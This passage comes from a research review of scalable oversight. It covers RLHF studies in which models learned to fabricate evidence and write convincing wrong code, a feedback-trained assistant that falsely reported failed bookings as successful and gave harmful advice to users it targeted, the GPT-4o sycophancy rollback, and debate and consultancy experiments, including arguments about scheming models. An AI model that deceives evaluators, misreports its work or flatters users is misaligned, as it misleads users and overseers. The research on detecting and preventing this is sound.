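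After training, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, evaluated the reading answers. They had access to the story and three minutes per question. Ten computing and engineering students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, with outputs from before and after RLHF. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

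| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, people who could consult the story were wrong about the trained model's answers more than half the time. The false positive rates cover the same questions before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the increase.

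Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible people did not produce the result. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming result is statistically the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.049 compared with 0.003 for each of the others.

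### What the models learned

Before RLHF, the reading model already invented evidence, but often did it badly. Its fabricated quotations were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it defended the same answer throughout and supplied evidence that sounded relevant, either made up or picked selectively from the text. Flaws in its reasoning were also harder to spot.

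The programming model learned something similar. Its wrong programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote, usually three to five, although the model had never encountered those tests in training. It made fewer of the crude mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its code also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made it harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the evaluator caught the mistake in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the mistakes in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

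To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, which rewarded only correct answers. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. Human approval rose slightly or fell. On the reading task, the training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well, and unconvinced evaluators often said they were unsure. How much reinforcement learning makes a model misleading on these tasks therefore depends on what it rewards.

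The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that became convincing as a by-product of training.

### The re-examination

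Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they reran the published code on the reading task with the general reward model, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published model from before RLHF already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

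They traced this odd behaviour to missing information. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer each question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86 to 88% of the questions.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. They couldn't check whether an answer was right or a quotation genuine, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. Since the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, making arguments sound better was almost the only way to raise the reward.

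Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup and trained again. To give both the model and the reward model the full story, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the prompts to resemble those of Khan and colleagues. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment, accuracy had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%.

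The repair changed several things at once, so they ran another test that kept the new model and prompts but removed the information again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that most of the improvement depended on the full story. But the reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for it. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed, but their effects were not tested separately.

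Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues reported. People can become easier to mislead while the model's accuracy stays flat, as in the invented example with 67.5% approval. Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so we don't know whether this happened in the repaired runs. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and training may have made those wrong answers more convincing. The model would then make fewer errors, but people would find them harder to catch.

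They repaired only one of the three settings because they had a tight academic budget and each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward, though its reward model had the same blind spot. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited each solution to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that evaluators struggled with, but they did not test whether it did.

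Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. People who supervise AI systems often cannot read everything relevant, and the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments hadn't seen the stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction. This last point is slightly overstated, because an appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model and the story is not among them. But a reader could easily miss this, and the main text doesn't mention it.

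The reply is a better defense of hiding the story from the reward model than of hiding it from the model in training. A grader without the text is a reasonable stand-in for a grader with no time to read it, though a harsher one than the experiment's own evaluators, who had three minutes with the story. Hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer is much harder to justify as realistic, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply the document. It also removed the honest way to earn a reward, which was to find the answer in the text.

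### What survives

The re-examination doesn't affect the measurements of human judgement. Thirty-five people with access to the stories accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained one. Training had made the arguments more convincing to a reward model that couldn't read the story, and they also became more convincing to people who could. That transfer was the hardest part of the hypothesis to demonstrate.

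The claim that a standard pipeline produced the effect no longer stands. On the reading task, a model learned to mislead when it could rarely find the truth and its grader could never check it. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens when a model has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues expect that a sound setup would produce much smaller effects than those reported, which seems likely for the one setting they repaired.

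The programming result is now the better evidence, even though it had only ten evaluators and borderline statistics. Its reward was flawed in a way that resembled real graders, who also run a few easy tests and stop. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, so an honest solution was often possible in principle. Repeating the experiment with full descriptions and a more generous length limit would be more informative than any argument about the original.

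Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, writing that this is clearly true in theory and has happened in products. They question how strong the incentive is when paid annotators supply the ratings. They consider feedback from users a separate case.

### Training on users' reactions

Paid annotators usually have instructions and no personal stake in the answers they grade, whereas users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answers to their own questions and may reward an answer for being pleasant. User feedback costs developers nothing and reflects what keeps people coming back, so companies have reason to train on it.

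In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from users simulated by language models, to test where this could lead. The simulated users had four kinds of conversation with it: therapy-like talks, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Over several rounds, the training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of response that had earned a thumbs-up and less likely to produce those that had earned a thumbs-down. Micah Carroll, a joint first author, later worked on the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

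The booking conversations resemble Lang and colleagues' example of hidden errors. The assistant tries to make a booking, the tool fails, and the user cannot see the failure. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant lower when it admitted the problem. During training, it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement. The starting model had safety training and rarely did any of this, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

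In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The team therefore repeated the therapy-like conversations with a population in which only some users would give positive feedback to harmful advice. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave them harmful advice, while it treated everyone else properly. A developer who read 100 random conversations would expect about two to involve such users. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

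Adding conventional safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like talks, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It improved scores on the standard tests, which therefore overstated the improvement in safety. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

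No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers. The results show what training does with such users, but they don't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues argue that a very small number would be enough to have this effect. They also say that paid annotators should be harder to exploit, because a model normally has no information about the annotator who will grade it and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the feedback, the model can adapt to the person in the conversation.

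A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

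The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' reactions. It completed the release on 25 April, began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later called the launch decision "the wrong call".

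This evidence comes from a real product with real users, unlike the experiments, but it shows the cause less clearly. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the feedback reward removed. The fault was excessive agreement, which overlaps only partly with persuading people that wrong answers are right. It was also conspicuous enough for the company to recognise within days, whereas people who accepted convincing wrong answers would see nothing to complain about.

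### Two studies of the same reading test

Khan and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both used questions from QuALITY, but their experiments differ in almost every other way, so their results do not directly contradict each other, though they can appear to.

| | Khan and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models arguing before the judge | Two in debate, one in consultancy | One |
| Who chose the answer to defend | The experimenters | The model |
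| What the arguing model could read | The whole story | Usually only the opening, in training |
| What the human judge could read | The arguments and quotations | The argument and the story, for three minutes |
| What the scoring model could read during optimisation | The arguments, without the story | The argument, without the story |
| Quotations | A tool marked the genuine ones | Nothing checked them |
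| Method of optimisation | Choosing the best of up to 16 samples | Reinforcement learning |
| Main comparison | Debaters of different strengths | One model before and after training |

The scoring model could not read the story in either study, so this restriction alone cannot explain the different outcomes. But in Khan and colleagues' study, the scorer chose among arguments by models that could read the story, and a debater gained little from a quotation that the tool had marked as unverified. Wen and colleagues' model often had to argue for an answer when it could not work out the right one, and an invented quotation could score as well as a real one.

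Wen and colleagues' evaluators could look up any passage they doubted. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story and depended entirely on what the debaters chose to show them, yet they did well. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that three minutes with a long text may help a judge less than two opposing advocates and a reliable check on their quotations.

The studies are most comparable when a single model argues without an opponent, and in that setting both suggest that optimising the model for approval can make the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues' model judge became less accurate as they selected more persuasive consultants, even with verified quotations. However, half of the consultants in their experiments had to defend a wrong answer.

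Wen and colleagues compared the same 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on approval, and by their own measure it had hardly become better at the task. Their result therefore cannot show that more capable models mislead people more. To test that, researchers would have to give models of different ability the same training and count how many wrong answers people accept from each. Williams and colleagues took a small step in this direction by repeating their training on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased in the largest model too, but they had tuned the method less carefully for the Gemma models, so their figures are weak evidence about whether size makes the problem better or worse.

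## Whether the gain comes from hidden evidence or from better argument

When the judge cannot read the story, a debater can help by quoting a passage that settles the question or by reasoning about the passages better than the judge would alone. Only the reasoning helps when nothing is hidden from the judge, so the optimistic view depends on how much of the gain on QuALITY came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, which is some reason to suspect that much of the gain came from the quotations.

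The usual baseline is a judge who answers alone, without the story. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that this judge has less information than one who reads a debate about the story. A higher score after the debate therefore doesn't show that the arguments helped. A fairer baseline is a judge who sees the same quotations without the arguments, which one group had already tried in 2022.

### Quotations without arguments

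For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a QuALITY question. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. The team gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose an answer. All of them could search the story, some also saw the selected passages, and others saw both the passages and the arguments.

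Adding the passages improved workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments as well did not improve it further. On questions where the wrong option met both of the team's criteria for a tempting distractor, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and passages, and 71.7% with the story, passages and arguments. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

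The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so the team suspected that rebuttals might help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added counter-arguments, kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and selected passages, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with counter-arguments too. The differences were not statistically significant. Annotators rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing doesn't obviously explain the result. A judge with five minutes and a few well-chosen passages can often find the answer in the story, which leaves little for an argument to add.

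### Skilled people as debaters

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did not let judges read the story, and they recruited better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and stop whenever they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

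The amount of evidence cannot explain this difference, because judges did better with debates even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with quotations. But the debates also contained quotations chosen by both sides, and one passage that contradicts the wrong answer may help a judge more than five that fit it. In 52% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would probably have quoted that evidence, which would have helped the judge, though a judge who could read the story would need less of this help.

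When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and judges rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent's points. It was also poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

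The four results suggest that more skilled arguers make the judge more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the judge never had access to the story. The researchers say it isn't clear how the result would carry over to differences in reasoning skill.

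When the judge cannot read the story, a better advocate may help even without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to argue for a single round, and judge accuracy rose with the skill of both debaters and consultants, who argue alone. The models presumably learned, among other things, to find good quotations.

### Nine tasks, six with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first large comparison of the two kinds of gap, using 128 questions from each of nine question sets. In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for assigned answers to judges of different strengths.

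Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task (hidden article, visible text and images). That is a low bar. In effect, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues put it, the comparison shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The comparison with a judge answering alone is harder for debate to win:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, hidden article | Debate compared with the judge alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
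|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, and for these two Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all. On image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could serve as judge, debate made no clear difference. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, who had worked on the experiment with human debaters, called the lack of positive results "a little bit disappointing".

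Even on the tasks with a hidden article, all the judges did best when they were given the article itself. Debate lost some of the information they could have used by reading it directly.

Poor judging may be part of the problem. Developers usually train and test models on answering questions, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this makes the models better at answering alone than at weighing two arguments. When the researchers asked judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy tended to fall or stay the same. They guess that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

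Kenton and colleagues also tested whether stronger debaters helped, using Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. When nothing was hidden, both the ratings and judge accuracy varied less. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage grew with the debaters' overall strength in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but did not clearly do so here. Across all the tasks, Kenton and colleagues concluded that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy "more modestly than in previous studies".

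This is weaker evidence against the optimistic view than it looks, because the experiment included few cases of a weak judge listening to a much stronger debater. The main judge in this part of the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater. Results were broadly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, but only the debaters based on Gemini 1.5 Pro were clearly stronger than that judge.

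### A critic for code and logic

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks with no hidden evidence, using newer models and a tougher baseline. They compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, so no model had to argue for an assigned answer. The problems were 976 programming puzzles from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

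They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives little credit for approving everything. Each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", gets its own F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is how often the judge is right when giving that verdict, and recall is the share of answers deserving the verdict that receive it. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41, because the F1 for "incorrect" is zero. A judge who accepts 60 of the correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

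The team added competition mathematics in June 2026, in a rewritten post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The scores below come from that post. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution with no further argument.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
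| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
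| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge a simpler prompt, and they consider the lower figure more reliable. The other two pairs showed no effect, although the data can't rule out gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

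Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. As a share of all verdicts, accepted wrong answers were 7.3 percentage points lower under debate than under consultancy for the larger Qwen pair, 10.0 points lower for Gemini and 9.2 points lower for Opus. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, fell from roughly 61% to 33% for Qwen, 49% to 22% for Gemini and 70% to 47% for Opus. Judges rejected correct answers about as often under debate as under consultancy.

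Extra text does not explain the gain. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that independently solved the problem and defended its own solution. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points. Rebuttals had no measurable effect. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

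### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that alone doesn't meet the first condition. The debaters in all five pairs had this advantage, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but judging 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, yet two pairs didn't gain. In those two, the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic, so the critic had nothing to add.

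To study the second condition, the team had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge did any of its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters / judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
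| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 67% | 53% | 25% |

One successful debate concerned a program that had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no errors and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the program allowed totals that no tree could have. The judge worked through the case of a three-node tree, which neither debater had tried, and correctly rejected the program because it would accept a total below the minimum of 5.

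In a debate between gpt-oss models, the critic correctly pointed out that the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The other judge also received a decisive objection but, unlike this one, tested it.

No person checked Claude Opus's ratings, though the drop from 82% to 16% is too large to be explained by slightly inconsistent scoring. A bigger problem is that both conditions held for three pairs and failed for the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether each condition is necessary or whether both are just signs of a more capable pair of models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

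### Checking or rubber-stamping

A third possible explanation for the gain is that the judge simply copies the verdict of a critic that judges better than it does. For the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. On the programming tasks, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues write in their post that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's greater ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping".

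This is difficult to reconcile with verification rates near 100%. A judge can work through an example and still adopt the critic's conclusion, so the ratings may show that it did some checking but not that the checking decided the verdict. It matters which account is right because the critic in these experiments was free to agree and had no reason to mislead. A judge that copies an honest expert becomes more accurate, but it would not gain accuracy by copying a dishonest one. One reader of the post objected on these grounds that the setup was a grader with some scaffolding rather than real adversarial debate.

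The judge and critic also came from the same developer in every pair, and usually from the same model family. Related models may find each other's explanations easier to follow, which would exaggerate the benefit of debate, but they may also share blind spots, which would reduce it.

A further test shows that the gain depends on the judge being weaker than the model it judges. Elasky and colleagues took the larger Qwen pair's programming transcripts and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. Consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate's hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without help.

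The choice of baseline matters even more in mathematics. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, which had shown no gain on code. But all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence of its solution than with the solution alone. Full debate was 4.9 points better than the solution alone for the larger Qwen pair, about the same for gpt-oss and 5.0 points worse for the smaller Qwen pair. Most of debate's apparent gain over consultancy in mathematics therefore came from avoiding the harm done by one-sided advocacy.

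The same reader worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges approve more answers in consultancy. When the team recalculated the results with plain accuracy, all five gains remained statistically significant but were smaller, at 8 to 11 points on code and logic and 2.5 and 5.0 points in mathematics.

### When debaters confuse the judge

Other recent evidence is less favourable. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The models then debated before a much weaker judge, either GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3 4B, that could see the whole question. Judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When each model argued independently, judges were right 57.0% of the time.

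In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments with a hidden story, judges did slightly better with debates than with independent arguments, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the exchange between the debaters lowered the judge's accuracy by an average of nearly 8 points. GPT-4o mini judged 64% to 69% of debates correctly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 33% to 35% on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Debating seems to have made the wrong answer more convincing on the questions furthest beyond the judge's ability. Elasky and colleagues' second condition could explain this if such small judges couldn't check what they read, but Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether they could.

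One proposed method lets the models change their answers and look for the exact point where they disagree. This raised accuracy to 62.1%. But the two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and the judge then adopted their answer more than 99% of the time, so the score mostly reflects how often the models agreed on the right answer. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have given 64.6%. The method also assumes that both models are honest, so it avoids the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

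### What would settle it

In studies where the judge sees all the evidence, researchers have more often varied the judge than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues had different judges assess their Qwen transcripts, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also keeps the debater the same throughout. Such experiments show which judges benefit from a debate, but they can't show whether better debaters make it more useful.

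Two studies have come closer. Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters, but the judge was mostly at least as strong as the debaters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues kept one fairly weak judge and found an upward trend. This is the best evidence so far for the optimistic view when nothing is hidden from the judge, but it comes only from grade-school arithmetic.

A better test would use one weak judge and hard questions, and let the judge see everything the debaters see. Only the debaters would change, from models at the judge's level to models far above it. The answers under debate would stay the same, because a stronger proposer would otherwise also supply more correct ones. As the debaters improve, judge accuracy should rise if debate works through better argument, and stay flat if it works only by passing on hidden evidence. GPQA would suit this test because Kenton and colleagues have already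 used it both with an article explaining the answer, which only the debaters can read, and without one. Running the same debaters on both versions would show how much of any improvement depends on the article.

If accuracy rose even when the judge could see all the evidence, the judge might still be copying the stronger model acting as critic. Experimenters could test this by instructing the critic to argue for the wrong verdict on half the questions. If the judge merely followed the critic, they would make more mistakes on those questions as the critic became more convincing. Checking the critic's claims should make the judge much harder to mislead.

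## Whether the model defends an assigned answer or its own

A consultant that is assigned an answer is usually given the wrong one half the time, whereas a deployed model defends its own answer, which is usually right. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the correct answer to 88% of the questions about a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions about images.

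On the text questions with nothing hidden, a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50% when the consultant was assigned an answer and 84% when it chose its own, without judging any better. The low consultancy scores that Khan and colleagues reported are therefore a poor guide to how accurate the same judge would be with a model that chose its own answers.

### The case for letting the model choose

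Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline and that debate researchers should check whether debate beats open consultancy. In open consultancy, the model picks a side, argues for it, and is rewarded with the probability that the judge gives to that side. After training, users take the model's answer without consulting the judge.

Roger argues that training limits what a model can do when it chooses which answer to defend, even if it is scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Suppose the judge would give probability c to the correct answer after hearing the best case for it, and probability w to the wrong answer after hearing the best case for that. A model that can predict both numbers, and has learned to be as convincing as possible, will defend the correct answer whenever c is greater than w, whatever it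 would prefer. Assigned consultancy also does better than chance only when c is greater than w. If w is greater, a schemer can give the wrong answer every time, while assigned consultancy can still be right half the time. But Roger points out that anyone who knew w was greater for a question could do just as well by picking an answer at random.

He also thinks that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate, for instance when the judge's impressions are unreliable. In an invented example, a judge rates arguments for the correct answer 55% on average and arguments for the wrong one 50%, but any single rating may be off by up to 30 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A judge who compares the two arguments in a debate will then be right only about 58% of the time. An open consultant cannot predict the errors, so it does best by always arguing for the side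 with the higher average, which is the correct one. Accuracy in a debate therefore depends on the size of the truth's advantage, whereas a perfectly trained open consultant needs only some advantage on each question.

Roger calls the assumptions behind this example "somewhat unrealistic". One is that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing argument beside it.

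Letting the model choose which answer to defend may also suit problems that need a long calculation. A debater or consultant with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half the time the result will count against that answer. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

### Two objections from debate researchers

Julian Michael, who had helped introduce consultancy as a baseline, replied below the post that the even split was meant for measurement, not practical use. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it "while not supervising it at all". With an even split, any score above 50% must come from something the judge learned through the protocol. Michael also thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which a model defends the answer it expects to win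 with.

Akbir Khan, the first author of the study of persuasive debaters, disputed the condition that c is greater than w. A consultant could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one argument might accept it. In a debate, the judge would read both arguments and have to choose between them. Khan argued that if wrong answers are at least as convincing as right ones, a scheming model that is free to choose which answer to defend will always choose to mislead. An experimenter who assigned the sides would make it defend the truth half the time.

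Roger accepted that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate once models are very capable, but he saw the point at which this happens as an empirical question. The evidence at the time mildly favoured him. Even after optimisation, consultants in Khan and colleagues' tests were still more convincing when they defended the correct answer, although the difference in how often the judge believed them had narrowed. Roger gave open consultancy a 70% chance of beating debate on QuALITY if the consultant was trained with reinforcement learning, and a 50% chance on GPQA.

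### How judges respond to a model's own mistakes

Kenton and colleagues tested open sides a few months later. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each question directly, then selected the consultancies in which its assigned side matched its own answer. For open debate, they reused the same debates and marked the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. The model was therefore defending its own answer, but it had not been trained to choose the most convincing one. The experiment therefore tests how judges handle honest mistakes and leaves Roger's prediction about trained models untested.

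Under open consultancy, judges usually believed the model, and were about as likely to do so when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Under open debate, they sided with the protagonist less often, so they were slightly less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Much of this benefit doesn't show up in overall accuracy. On questions about a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. This is partly because right answers were so common. If a model is right 84% of the time, a one-point drop in the judge's accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of about five points on its wrong ones. If the model is right 88% of the time, the same drop cancels a gain of more than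 seven points. Judges can therefore catch many more mistakes under a protocol and still be less accurate overall.

Assigning sides exaggerates how often a judge meets a wrong answer, but it may also make the typical wrong answer look too easy to reject. When consultants defended correct answers, judges were about equally accurate whether the side was assigned or chosen by the model, but when consultants defended wrong answers, judges did worse if the model had chosen the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model makes its own mistakes on harder questions, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike.

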